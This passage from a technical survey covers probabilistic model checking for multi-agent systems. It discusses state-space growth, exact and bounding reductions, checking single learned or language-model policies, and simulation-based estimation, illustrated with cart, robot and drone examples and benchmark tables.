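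| Processes | States | Total time | Time spent building the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32,767 | 5 s | 4 s |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 559 s | 545 s |
| 22, asymmetric variant | 2,097,152 | 2,082 s | 2,050 s |
| 22 | 4,194,303 | timed out | timed out during building |

The number of states doubles with each process, so going from 20 to 22 processes pushed the run past the time limit. However, the running time does not depend only on the number of states. The same tool handled another model with a million states in 6 seconds, but timed out on a third model with a quarter as many.

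*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024), the report of a 2023 tool competition, provides a broader test. It measured how long tools took to build complete state spaces on a 16-core machine with 128 GB of memory. On 25 of the 229 benchmarks, every tool either timed out after 30 minutes or did not support the benchmark. Storm's standard engine built 202 of the remaining 204 state spaces and timed out on the other two. The parallel version of the tool Momba was on average 9.1 times faster than its sequential version, but for the robots above, that speed-up does not offset the addition of even one robot.

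The main tool for games between agents is PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM. If opposing agents choose simultaneously, the solver must find an optimal mixture of actions for every state in every sweep, usually by solving a small linear programme. When twenty waiting carts are split into two opposing teams of ten, each team has 1,024 joint actions, so that single state needs a 1,024 by 1,024 table of values. According to Parker, decision diagrams, which store repeated parts of a model only once, have helped with ordinary decision processes and turn-based games, but it is unclear how to adapt them to simultaneous choices.

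Older comparisons mostly show which kinds of model each tool supported. In the 2019 competition, according to *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020), Storm supported 96 of 100 benchmarks, mcsta 86, EPMC 63 and PRISM 58. All four tools supported only 43 of the same benchmarks. Forejt and colleagues had already solved a network protocol model with 1.46 million states by the time of their tutorial.

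#### Running out of memory and running out of time

A program runs out of memory when the model exceeds a certain size, which we can estimate in advance. Running the program longer does not help, but storing states more compactly can. In the 2023 competition, Momba's original engine used at least 16 bytes for every variable of a state, while Storm packed the variables into as few bits as possible. At two bits per cart, Storm's format would take 17 GB to record all joint states of twenty carts, while Momba's would take at least 1,100 GB.

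Compression does not always help. Storm has a second engine that builds a decision diagram, then converts it to an explicit model. This engine failed on four benchmarks because its decision diagrams needed too much memory, while Storm's standard engine had no memory failures in the test.

Time is harder to predict because it depends on the algorithm as well as the model's size. In *UMB*, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a continuous-time model of an attack on Bitcoin. Storm built its 11,475 states, reduced them to 7,551 and saved the result in under three seconds. The tool mcsta then answered the question in 13 seconds, but Storm's own algorithm had no answer after two minutes. A larger machine would have made little difference, because memory was not the limit.

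Hartmanns and colleagues separated the two kinds of failure more systematically when they tested linear programming with a 10-minute limit. At its default settings, Gurobi timed out on 16 of the 80 problems and stopped with an error on three. The errors include both memory failures and cases where the solver wrongly found that no solution exists. Timeouts were therefore more common than memory failures, at least among problems that researchers had already selected as manageable.

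### Estimating the size before building

The following procedure needs only the description of the agents and the formula.

1. For each agent, multiply the numbers of values of its variables and remove combinations that cannot occur.
2. Multiply the results for all agents, then multiply by the number of states of the surroundings and by the number of live monitor states.
3. Calculate the numbers of state-action pairs and transitions in the same way.
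4. Allow 16 bytes per transition and 8 per state-action pair. For each state, allow 8 bytes for the index and 8 for every value the algorithm keeps. Add a margin for the states that the program has to remember while it builds the model.
5. Divide the number of transitions by the number the machine can process per second to get the time for one sweep, then multiply by the expected number of sweeps.
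6. Build the model with fewer agents and compare the real numbers with the estimates.

The board game shows how close the estimate in steps 1 and 2 can be. In a small version, two trees each have 0, 1 or 2 pieces of fruit left, a raven is 0, 1 or 2 steps away, and the die is either unthrown or shows one of four results. The estimate is therefore $3\cdot3\cdot3\cdot5=135$ states. The model has 90, because play stops when the raven arrives or the trees are empty, and the die then no longer matters. The full game has four trees with up to four pieces of fruit each, a raven that starts five steps away and six results on the die. Its estimate is $5^4\cdot6\cdot7=26{,}250$ states, which is about 17 per cent too high.

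For three of the robots on the 100-cell floor and a formula whose monitor has two live states, the product has 2 million states, 250 million state-action pairs and 2 billion transitions. The transitions take 32 GB and the index of state-action pairs takes 2 GB. Interval iteration keeps two values per state, which adds only 32 MB, so the model fits into 64 GB. A fourth robot would raise the total to about 33,000 GB, and the model would then need a reduction such as symmetry, abstraction or decomposition.

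The time for three robots is less certain. At 100 million transitions per second, one sweep takes 20 seconds. The models that Forejt and colleagues measured needed between 118 and 70,681 sweeps, so the calculation could take anywhere from 39 minutes to 16 days. Solving the two-robot model would give a first indication of which is more likely. Its product has 20,000 states and 2 million transitions, so each sweep takes about 0.02 seconds, and even 70,681 sweeps would take less than half an hour.

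## Reducing the model, and what each reduction gives up

The full model for four robots on the 100-cell floor takes about 33,000 GB, so any calculation for them has to use a smaller model. Some smaller models give exactly the same probabilities as the full model. Others give an upper bound on the collision probability. Models whose results can be too high or too low give only an estimate, which doesn't guarantee that the system meets its requirement.

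### Reductions that keep the answer exact

#### Counting identical agents

Twenty identical carts have 3.5 billion joint states, but the collision formula does not depend on which cart is where. It is enough to know how many carts are waiting, crossing and done. Twenty carts can be divided among three states in

$$\binom{22}{2}=231$$

ways, so 231 counts replace the 3.5 billion joint states. The joint action becomes the number $g$ of waiting carts that go. If the junction is empty, none of them enters with probability $0.1^g$ and exactly one enters with probability $g\cdot0.9\cdot0.1^{g-1}$. In all other cases they collide.

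Merging all collisions into one bad state leaves 42 states. The other 41 states have 441 actions in total, compared with 27 billion joint actions in the full model.

This reduction requires the carts to be symmetric, meaning that swapping two carts, along with their actions, leaves every transition probability and every label in the formula unchanged. Joint states that differ only by such a swap then have the same highest and lowest collision probabilities. The resulting policy determines how many carts to send but not which ones, so the carts also need a rule for choosing, such as sending the lowest-numbered waiting cart first.

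A property that refers specifically to cart 1 breaks the symmetry. For "no cart enters before cart 1", the model must track cart 1 separately, but the other 19 carts remain interchangeable, which gives $3\cdot\binom{21}{2}=630$ states before the monitor is added. If ten carts start with probability 0.9 and ten with probability 0.8, each group has 66 possible combinations of counts, and the model has $66^2=4{,}356$ states. If all twenty carts have different starting probabilities, symmetry does not reduce the number of states.

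Counting works best for many agents with few states each, because $n$ agents have only $n!$ orderings to merge. Three identical robots on the 100-cell floor have 171,700 states instead of a million. For four robots, the stored model shrinks from about 33,000 GB to about 1,400 GB. Ten robots still have $4\cdot10^{13}$ states after the reduction.

#### Merging equivalent states

Bisimulation also finds equivalent states that do not arise from swapping agents. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and every action in one has a matching action in the other, meaning one that leads to each group of bisimilar states with the same probability. An algorithm for finding these groups starts by grouping states with the same labels, then splits any group in which some action has no match until no group needs splitting.

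For the two carts, let "collision" be the only label, and let CC be final. The algorithm starts with CC in one group and the other eight states in another. From WW, some joint action leads to CC with probability 0.81. From CW and WC, the highest such probability is 0.18, and from the remaining five states it is 0. The algorithm therefore splits the eight states into {WW}, {CW, WC} and the five safe states. The states within each group now have matching actions, so the algorithm stops. The resulting four-state model has the same highest collision probability as the nine-state model, 459/539.

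Bisimulation preserves every PCTL formula built from the chosen labels. However, this algorithm needs the full list of states, so it makes the model easier to solve but not to build. Small differences can also prevent merging. If cart 1 starts with probability 0.9 and cart 2 with probability 0.9001, CW and WC are no longer bisimilar.

A weaker condition, called stutter bisimulation, ignores how many steps a run spends inside a group. El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021) define a version for several agents in *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)* and prove that it preserves PCTL formulas without X or deadlines. It therefore preserves a bound on the probability of ever colliding, but not a bound on the probability of colliding within ten steps.

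#### Storing repeated parts once

A decision diagram leaves the model unchanged but represents each function of the joint state as a graph without repeated parts. To test a joint state of twenty carts for a collision, a program can read the carts one by one and store only whether it has found one in the junction so far. The diagram therefore needs at most two nodes per cart to represent all 11.5 million collision-free states. If the carts are identical, the highest collision probabilities depend only on how many carts are in each state, so a diagram with at most 1,771 nodes can hold the values for all 3.5 billion joint states.

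Compression fails when few values repeat. If every cart has a slightly different starting probability, nearly every collision-free state can have its own collision probability, and the diagram needs a separate end node for each value. The solution is then not compact, even though the transition probabilities may still be, since they are products of twenty small tables.

The diagram's size also depends on the order in which it reads the variables, and with a poor order it can use more memory than it saves. Suppose twenty carts use ten junctions, with carts 1 and 11 at the first, carts 2 and 12 at the second, and so on. If the diagram reads the carts in numerical order, then after ten carts it has to distinguish all $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations of occupied junctions. If it reads cart 11 straight after cart 1, cart 12 straight after cart 2, and so on, it again needs at most two nodes per cart.

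### Reductions that give a bound

#### Abstraction

An abstraction merges states that are not equivalent. It gives an upper bound on the collision probability if every merged state allows the worst behaviour of all the states it replaces. The bound may be useless if the merging is too coarse. For example, if the states W and C become a single state "not done", two waiting carts and two colliding carts have the same abstract state. That state must count as a collision, so the bound is 1 from the start.

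El Mqirmi and colleagues tested a finer abstraction on three simulated agents that collect six flags in a building with cameras and then walk to a goal. The full model has about 820 million states, compared with about 15,000 for one agent. The abstract model replaces single steps with longer actions, such as moving to another room. All agents must finish their current action before any starts the next, which keeps the model small but can leave agents waiting.

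An agent's chance of being caught depends on how it passes a camera. Between hall A and room A, it is 0.18 in direct view and 0.06 when hidden. El Mqirmi and colleagues use the highest value for each passage for the safety requirements, so the calculated capture probabilities are upper bounds. They use the lowest values for the requirement to reach the goal, so the calculated success probabilities are optimistic and are not guarantees.

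They generated 1,000 abstract joint policies and checked them with Storm. Only one met all the requirements. They then trained neural networks to follow it and measured how often the agents were caught:

| Agent | Permitted probability of capture | Calculated for the abstract policy | Measured after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | below 0.30 | 0.297 | 0.118 |
| 3 | below 0.30 | 0.176 | 0.052 |

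The measured values are well below the calculated ones, as expected from a cautious bound. During training, a shield blocked every action that departed from the abstract policy. Without the shield, the agents entered a state outside the policy in 61% of training episodes. El Mqirmi and colleagues switched the shield off for the final tests, so the measured values, which come from 10,000 repetitions of each evaluation, do not prove that the networks always follow the policy.

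The shield also uses a more permissive condition than stutter bisimulation, because stutter bisimulation would force the agents to change rooms simultaneously. The permissive condition still preserves formulas about one agent's labels and formulas whose only temporal operator is "eventually". It therefore preserves a bound on the probability of a collision, but not the priority rule ¬cross₂ W cross₁, which combines two agents' labels under a weak until.

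In *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies*, Riley, Calinescu and colleagues (2021) built their abstract model by hand. Two robots patrol six rooms of a nuclear plant, one of which has high radiation. They must visit every room three times, keep enough battery charge and limit the total risk of radiation damage to 0.20. The abstract model records only which room each robot is in and how many times the robots have visited each room. PRISM computed a policy for it, and the robots then learned the detailed movements in a simulator, within the limits of that policy.

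Over 200 training episodes, the restricted robots stayed within the permitted risk and soon learned to conserve enough charge. The unrestricted robots took more than 150 episodes to learn to complete the patrol reliably. Their final policy had the lowest possible radiation risk but violated the battery requirement.

Riley and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers only the abstract model. The model bases battery use on the longest distance between two locations, which gives a cautious estimate, but it bases radiation risk on the average time a robot is expected to spend in the room, which a slow robot can exceed. It also omits movement within rooms and along hallways, so it cannot show whether the robots collide there.

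#### Splitting the problem between agents

Assume-guarantee reasoning replaces the joint problem with one problem per agent. Each agent's policy is computed to guarantee that agent's own requirement, assuming that the others meet theirs. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Low and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to two agents that move independently and share a reward. Agent 1 must satisfy a formula $\varphi_1$ with probability at least $1-\delta_1$, and agent 2 a formula $\varphi_2$ with probability at least $1-\delta_2$.

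Let $x_h(s,a)$ be the probability that agent 1 is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. Let $y_h(t,b)$ be the probability that agent 2 is in state $t$ and takes action $b$ at that step, and let $r_h(s,a,t,b)$ be the shared reward for this combination. For agent 1, the method solves

$$\max_x\ \min_y\ \sum_{h}\ \sum_{s,a}\ \sum_{t,b}\ x_h(s,a)\;y_h(t,b)\;r_h(s,a,t,b),$$

where $x$ must satisfy agent 1's requirement and $y$ must satisfy agent 2's. In this calculation, the partner may choose the policy that is worst for the shared reward, but only among the policies that meet its own requirement. For a fixed $x$, the minimisation is a linear programme. Linear programming duality turns it into a maximisation, so a single linear programme solves the whole problem for agent 1. A second one does the same for agent 2.

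The two policies together violate $\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2$ with probability at most $\delta_1+\delta_2$. This safety guarantee holds without the assumption about the partner, because the probability of $\varphi_1$ depends only on agent 1's own policy and movements. The assumption makes the guaranteed reward less pessimistic.

In the first experiment, each agent had to reach a goal on a grid and avoid an obstacle with probability at least 0.9. The agents earned 2 points for each step in different cells and 1 point for each step in the same cell.

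| | 4 by 4 grid | 8 by 8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in the joint problem | 512,000 | 10,240,000 |
| Variables in one agent's problem | 4,609 | 23,041 |
| Time for the joint problem | 111 s | 34,181 s |
| Time for both agents' problems | 2.2 s | 57 s |
| Share of the best possible reward | 97.9% | 98.6% |

On the larger grid, splitting the problem cut the time from nine and a half hours to about a minute. The reward figures are less impressive than they look, because any policy earns at least half the maximum and agents with different goals are usually in different cells anyway. Kalagarla and colleagues prove a lower bound on the reward but give no general bound on how far it falls short of the optimum.

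The requirement must be a conjunction of one formula per agent, and G ¬(cross₁ ∧ cross₂) is not. A timetable can replace it with two stricter formulas: "cart 1 is done within five steps" and "cart 2 stays out of the junction for the first five steps". If both hold, the carts cannot collide. Cart 2 can satisfy its formula with certainty, while cart 1 fails with probability

$$9\cdot0.2^5-8\cdot0.1^5=0.0028.$$

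The collision probability is therefore at most 0.0028, but carts that see each other can take turns with no risk of collision. The timetable is also slower, because cart 2 waits for five steps even if cart 1 is done after two. The carts need 7.36 steps on average instead of 4.72.

#### Tensor trees

For eight agents with 1,000 states each, value iteration would have to store $10^{24}$ numbers. Wang and colleagues avoid this by storing a lower bound on the probability of success as a sum of products:

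$$V(s_1,\dots,s_N)\ \ge\ \sum_{z} v_z^1(s_1)\cdot v_z^2(s_2)\cdots v_z^N(s_N).$$

A large array such as $V$ is called a tensor. Each $v_z^i$ is a list with one number per state of agent $i$, so a single product for the eight agents needs only 8,000 numbers. The products form a tree because the method builds them backwards from success.

The root of the tree stands for success, with value 1. Each branch goes back one step in time and corresponds to one transition of the automaton for the formula. The labels of different agents are separate, so the condition on this transition splits into one condition $\alpha_i$ per agent. The method computes the new list for agent $i$ from the list at the parent vertex:

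$$v_{\text{child}}^i(s_i)=\min_{\gamma}\ \sum_{s_i'\text{ satisfies }\alpha_i}\gamma(s_i')\,v_{\text{parent}}^i(s_i').$$

Here $\gamma$ ranges over the distributions the model permits for agent $i$ in state $s_i$ under the chosen action, and no step involves a joint state.

Suppose that cart 2 has to stay out of the junction until cart 1 is done, and then has to finish as well. Once cart 1 is done, its list contains only ones, because nothing more is required of it. For cart 2, in the order W, C, D, the tree contains these lists:

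| Cart 2 | W | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| done at the next step | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| not done at the next step, done at the one after | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0 |
| sum | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1 |

The sum is the probability that cart 2 is done within two steps.

With exactly known probabilities and the whole tree in memory, the result is exact for the chosen policy. If the probabilities are uncertain, the bound becomes looser, because the method takes the worst distribution for each product separately. Suppose a crossing cart leaves the junction with a probability between 0.75 and 0.85 at each step. The worst case for "done at the next step" is 0.75. The worst case for "done at the step after that" is $0.15\cdot0.75=0.1125$, since leaving at the first step now counts as failure. The sum is 0.8625, which is lower than the true worst case of $1-0.25^2=0.9375$ for finishing within two steps, because the two products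 assume different probabilities for the same first step.

The size of the tree depends strongly on the formula. For the ordered crossing, a tree that covers ten steps has 56 vertices. Now take "the carts are not both in the junction until both are done". The condition for continuing has to be split into three parts:

- cart 1 is waiting, and cart 2 is in any state;
- cart 1 is crossing, and cart 2 is not;
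- cart 1 is done, and cart 2 is not.

Every vertex except the root then has three children, which gives about 29,500 vertices for ten steps and $10^{14}$ for thirty. The method can delete a branch whose values are all small. This lowers the bound, but the bound remains valid because all products are non-negative.

The policies are also restricted, since each agent chooses its action based only on its own state, the time and the state of the automaton. In the ordered crossing, the automaton records that cart 1 is done, so cart 2 can wait for that before it goes. The automaton for the other formula does not record this, so cart 2 has to rely on a timetable. Wang and colleagues suggest adding states to the automaton so that agents can react to each other more.

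Their largest benchmark has two drones and treats each drone's two coordinates as separate "agents", making four in total. Drone 2 must reach its zone before drone 1 reaches a different one, and both must avoid a forbidden area on the way. Random disturbances affect every movement. Each method divides the continuous space into cells and calculates a lower bound on the probability of success within 30 steps. SimRel tree is an earlier tensor-tree method that subtracts the same error at every step and in every state. The other comparison method, odIMDP, stores values for all joint cells.

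| Method | Joint cells | Memory | Time | Guaranteed probability | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tree, coarsest grid | 4.1 × 10⁷ | 2.2 MB | 3.3 s | 0.146 | 47% |
| New tree, finest grid | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 87 MB | 130 s | 0.414 | 45% |
| SimRel tree, finest grid | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 45 MB | 4.3 s | 0.072 | 44% |
| odIMDP, finest grid | 1.6 × 10⁵ | 17,000 MB | 46.8 hours | 0.027 | 56% |

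The new tree needs about 200 times less memory than odIMDP and guarantees a far higher probability. It needs about twice as much memory as SimRel tree on the same grid, but on its coarsest grid it guarantees twice the probability that SimRel tree does on its finest, with 20 times less memory. The guaranteed probabilities are averages over many starting positions, so the bound for a particular start can be lower.

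In simulation, the odIMDP controller succeeded most often, although its guarantee was the weakest. Its policy can use all four coordinates, while each of the tree's local policies uses only one. On a smaller benchmark with one car and two coordinates, methods that calculate with the joint state guaranteed up to 0.82, and the new tree at most 0.65. The tree is therefore most useful when the grid is too fine for the joint calculation.

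### When only some agents interact

Many large systems consist of small groups that rarely affect each other. If twenty carts use ten separate junctions, two at each, ten models with 9 states each can replace a joint model with 3.5 billion states. If each group also chooses its actions separately, the groups are independent, and the probability that no collision happens anywhere is the product of the ten groups' probabilities of avoiding a collision.

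Clustering connects any two agents that share an action and builds a separate product model for each connected group. The result is exact if the agents have no other influence on each other and each requirement concerns only one group. But one cart that uses two junctions joins their groups, and a chain of such carts can join all twenty.

Factored methods can reduce the model when the carts stand in a line and each shares a junction only with the carts next to it. Each cart's model then includes at most two neighbours and has at most 27 states, and the twenty models have 504 states in total. Cubuktepe and colleagues used this structure in 2020 for graph temporal logic, whose formulas describe an agent and its neighbours. The size of each agent's problem is exponential only in the number of neighbours. The solutions must still be consistent with each other, because cart 3, for example, appears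 in the models of carts 2 and 4 but can follow only one policy. If all twenty carts share one junction, every cart is a neighbour of every other, so each model includes all twenty carts and the method gives no reduction.

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues developed incremental synthesis, which starts with a few agents and adds more until all are included or computing resources run out. Each round can reuse results from the last. An intermediate safety result can be too optimistic because it leaves out collisions with the missing agents. With two carts, the lowest probability of avoiding a collision is 0.15. With three carts that all go at once, the probability of a collision in the first step alone is 0.972, so the lowest probability of avoiding one is below 0.03. A policy found for a few agents therefore needs a separate check with all of them.

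Faruq and colleagues (2018) divide tasks among a team of robots using a sequential model, which covers robot 1 first, then robot 2 with the tasks left unfinished, and so on. The robots' state counts are therefore added instead of multiplied. Twenty robots with 100 cells each give 2,000 states, times the number of automaton states, instead of $10^{40}$. This works for tasks that any one robot can do alone, such as inspecting a room. Because only one robot moves at a time in the model, checking it cannot reveal a collision between two robots that work simultaneously.

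### Checking agents in pairs

A collision always involves at least two carts, so the risk for a whole fleet can be bounded by checking every pair. The union bound states that

$$\Pr(\text{any collision})\ \le\ \sum_{i<j}\Pr(\text{carts } i \text{ and } j \text{ collide}).$$

Twenty carts make $20\cdot19/2=190$ pairs. To keep the total risk at most 1%, it is enough to keep each pair's risk at most $0.01/190\approx0.000053$, or about 0.005%. With 100 carts, there are 4,950 pairs, and the limit per pair falls to about 0.0002%.

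The inequality holds even if the collisions depend on each other, and it overestimates the risk only slightly when they are rare. Suppose that each of the twenty carts is in the junction at a given moment with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The probabilities for all pairs add up to 0.019, while the true probability that at least two carts are there is 0.0169. The bound is useless when collisions are frequent. If three carts always go, each pair has a collision risk of at least 0.85, so the sum is more than 1.

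Each pair's risk must be correct for the full system, but a model with only two carts may get it wrong. Suppose every cart goes unless it sees another cart in the junction, and cart 2 arrives five steps after cart 1. With no other carts, the two can collide only if cart 1 has failed to start five times, so their risk is about $0.1^5\cdot0.82\approx0.000008$. Now suppose a third cart is in the junction when cart 1 arrives and leaves only after cart 2 has arrived. Carts 1 and 2 both wait for it, then try to go at the same time and collide with probability 0.82, which is 100,000 times their risk in the two-cart model.

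#### A study of learned drone policies

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, applied pairwise checking to teams of up to seven simulated drones. The drones fly on a 20 by 20 grid, exchange messages and have 200 steps to reach three targets. Neural networks control the drones, but a model checker cannot easily handle these networks, so Farooq and Iqbal trained decision trees to imitate them. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of test cases for five drones and in 96.8% for seven.

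PRISM then checked a separate model of about 160,000 reachable states for each pair. The other drones still affect the pair through their positions and messages, so Farooq and Iqbal represented them as random processes and estimated the transition probabilities from 1,000 simulated runs.

| Drones | Pairs | Sum of the pair risks | Comparison | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.10%, calculated with the joint model | 18 minutes |
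| 5 | 10 | 0.3% | 0.2%, simulated with the neural networks | 52 minutes |
| 7 | 21 | 0.41% | 0.38%, simulated | 3 hours 46 minutes |

All three sums are below the permitted 1% and slightly above the comparison value. This is good evidence that the method gives realistic estimates for these drones, but it does not make the sums guaranteed upper bounds, and Farooq and Iqbal do not claim they are.

The weak point is the model of the neighbours, which groups a drone's possible situations by region of the grid, number of neighbours and distance, then uses the average behaviour in each group. Averaging could hide a rare situation in which two drones wait for a third and then set off together. The typical group also has only 87 samples. Behaviour that occurs in 3.4% of cases has about a one-in-twenty chance of never appearing in 87 independent samples, and the pair risks for seven drones are far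 lower, between 0.008% and 0.042%. The number of groups is also inconsistent, since 16 regions, 4 neighbour levels and 3 distances make 192 groups, but the paper gives the total as 48.

Farooq and Iqbal also estimate how far the errors could add up. They allow an error of 0.08 percentage points for each of the 21 pairs, or 1.68 points in total, and conclude that the risk stays well below 1%. But 0.41% plus 1.68 points is 2.09%, more than twice the limit. The 0.08 points is also only the change in the total collision risk when they halved the number of simulated runs, not a proven maximum for the error in a pair.

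The decision trees add another uncertainty. With 2.1% disagreement per step over 200 steps, the paper's general bound allows the collision probability to rise by 4.2. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so this bound rules nothing out, and Farooq and Iqbal rely on simulation to compare the trees with the networks.

One proposal for making the neighbour model more cautious is to replace each estimated probability with a 99% confidence interval and calculate with the worst values. This is expected to raise the verified risk from 0.3% to about 0.8%, still below the limit. But a 99% interval misses the true probability one time in a hundred, and the model needs many intervals. Even with only one independent interval for each of the 44 groups that the simulations visited, the probability that all of them are correct is $0.99^{44}\approx0.64$. Wider intervals can correct for this, but not for errors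 caused by the grouping itself, because a drone may behave differently in two situations that the model treats as the same.

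## Checking one given policy, and how far the result carries

Often only one policy matters, such as the program that already drives the carts. Checking it takes much less computation than checking all policies, because each joint state has one joint action instead of many and the checker can skip every state the policy never reaches.

Suppose that twenty carts cross in numerical order, and each sets off only when the one before it is done. A run then passes through 41 joint states, two for each cart (one when it is its turn to start and one while it is crossing) and a final state in which all carts are done. These states have 81 transitions, while the full model has 3.5 billion states and 3.7 × 10¹⁵ transitions. None of the 41 states contains a collision, so the policy is certainly safe.

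A program can find these states without building the full model:

1. Start with the initial joint state, paired with the monitor's initial state.
2. Pick a state that still needs processing and ask the policy for its joint action there.
3. Work out the possible next states and their probabilities from the description of the agents, and add any new states to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every state on the list has its transitions.

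This produces the reachable part of the induced Markov chain. Because no choices remain, the Bellman equations for the collision probabilities lose their maximum over actions and become linear. The program needs only the policy's outputs, so the policy can be a table, a handwritten rule or a neural network of any size.

### Trained agents that take turns

*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) applies this construction to games in which each agent has its own neural network. A variable in the state records whose turn it is, and a small program passes the state to that agent's network. Storm then checks the finished chain.

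| Game | Event | Probability | States | Transitions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon battle, 5 health points each | agent 1 wins | 0.34 | 213 | 640 | 14 s |
| Pokémon battle, 20 health points each | agent 1 uses its last healing potion | 0.65 | 6,720 | 40,315 | 401 s |
| Three agents collect coins on a 4 by 4 grid | two agents collide | 0.36 | 199 | 275 | 47 s |
| Gambling game, 25 agents | agent 1 loses | 0 | 50 | 51 | 5 s |
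| Gambling game, 100 agents | agent 1 loses | 0 | 100 | 100 | 296 s |

Checking the whole model of the battle with 20 health points ran out of memory at 31.5 million states. In the gambling game, where each agent in turn chooses between two slot machines, the largest whole model that fit in memory had 23 agents and about 100 million states. The incremental method handled more than 100 agents.

That last result depends heavily on the policy. A chain with 100 states and 100 transitions has exactly one successor per state, so nothing random happens in it. The agents had learned never to use the riskier machine. A hundred agents with more varied behaviour could reach far more states.

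The method could not finish checking a full Pokémon battle with 100 health points within 24 hours. According to Gross, the method is limited by the size of the chain and the time needed to query the agents. In the gambling game, building one state took about 0.1 seconds with 25 agents and 3 seconds with 100.

### When the saving disappears

Gross treats a randomised policy as if it always chose its most probable action. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) instead follow every action with positive probability and weight the transitions by the action probabilities. They compare both methods with a check of the whole model, which gives the highest probability under any policy.

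| Game and event | Most probable action only | All actions of the policy | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: the chicken crosses the road | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) | 1 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
| Crazy Climber: a falling object hits the climber | 0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
| Avoidance: collision within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1 (15,625 states, 2 s) |

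In Crazy Climber, the shortcut gives a risk of zero for a policy that is certain to fail. Following all actions gives the right answer, but the chain then has as many states as the whole model. It also takes much longer to build, because the program has to query the network in every state. When the whole model fits into memory, it makes sense to check that model first, because if even the worst policy meets the bound, this one does too.

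Even very small probabilities remove the saving. If each of twenty waiting carts goes with probability 0.001 at every step, all 3.5 billion joint states are reachable.

Noisy transitions have a similar effect, because fixing the policy removes the choices but not the chance events. Robots that sometimes slip may reach every combination of cells on the 100-cell floor. With a deterministic policy, the chain still has only one joint action per state, so for four robots it takes up at most about 27 GB, compared with over 16,000 GB for the full model. A fifth robot can increase the chain's size to more than 5,000 GB.

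A policy with memory multiplies the number of states by up to the number of its memory modes. Recurrent neural networks are even harder to check, because their memory is a list of real numbers and may differ after every history. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) study teams of such agents in a nondeterministic environment without probabilities. They prove that no algorithm can decide every LTL formula for these systems, although formulas about a fixed number of steps are decidable.

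The fastest of these methods tracks only the range of values that each variable can take. In one small example, the network's output is always 0, but the calculated upper limit rises from 1 to 2 to 3 over three steps. The method can therefore prove that the output is at most 2 after two steps, but not after three. An exact encoding proves both, but it requires a search that can grow exponentially.

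To prove that the system never reaches a bad state, Hosseini and colleagues look for an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains every initial state, contains no bad state and has no transition leading out. The 41 states of the orderly carts form such a set. For recurrent networks, the search may end without an answer.

### Language models as policies

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies the same construction to a single agent controlled by a language model. For each reachable state, the program writes a prompt that describes the task and the state. It then extracts an action from the model's answer, or uses a default action if the answer is unusable. A fixed random seed makes the model give the same answer to the same prompt.

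The three tasks are to drive a taxi to a filling station before the fuel runs out, to cross a slippery frozen lake without falling into a hole, and to trade shares without going bankrupt.

| Policy | Runs out of fuel | Falls into the water | Goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result within 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
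| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral gets a perfect score on the lake without ever reaching the goal, like the carts that wait for ever. Its chain has only four states, while the shortest route to the goal passes through seven cells. A model that always answers "up", with the agent sliding back and forth along the top edge, would produce exactly the chain's four states and ten transitions.

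Almost all the running time is spent generating the language model's answers. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning, took 15,276 seconds for the 17 states of the lake task, or about 15 minutes per state. Llama took 678 seconds for 691 states of the trading task. The reinforcement-learning policies took at most 5 seconds on any task.

These were small models that ran on a single computer, so the scores don't show what the largest current models can do. Each result also applies only to one combination of model, prompt, answer parser and seed. DeepSeek gave two unusable answers in the taxi task, for example, so its policy there consists partly of the default action. Rewording the prompt creates a new policy, which needs a new check.

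The method also requires the model's action to depend only on the current state. If an agent keeps its conversation history, the state must include that history, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of steps because each run can produce a different history.

### Estimating the probability by simulation

Statistical model checking simulates many independent runs of the given policy and counts the violations, so it doesn't need to list the states. The policy may have any kind of memory, and simulating a step with twenty carts takes about ten times as much computation as simulating a step with two.

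Let $p$ be the true probability of a violation and $\hat p$ the proportion of violations in $n$ runs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error of $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

To keep this probability at or below $\delta$, it is enough that $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}\le\delta$. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

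| Error $\varepsilon$ | Confidence $1-\delta$ | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95% | 18,445 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 26,492 |
| 0.001 | 95% | 1,844,440 |

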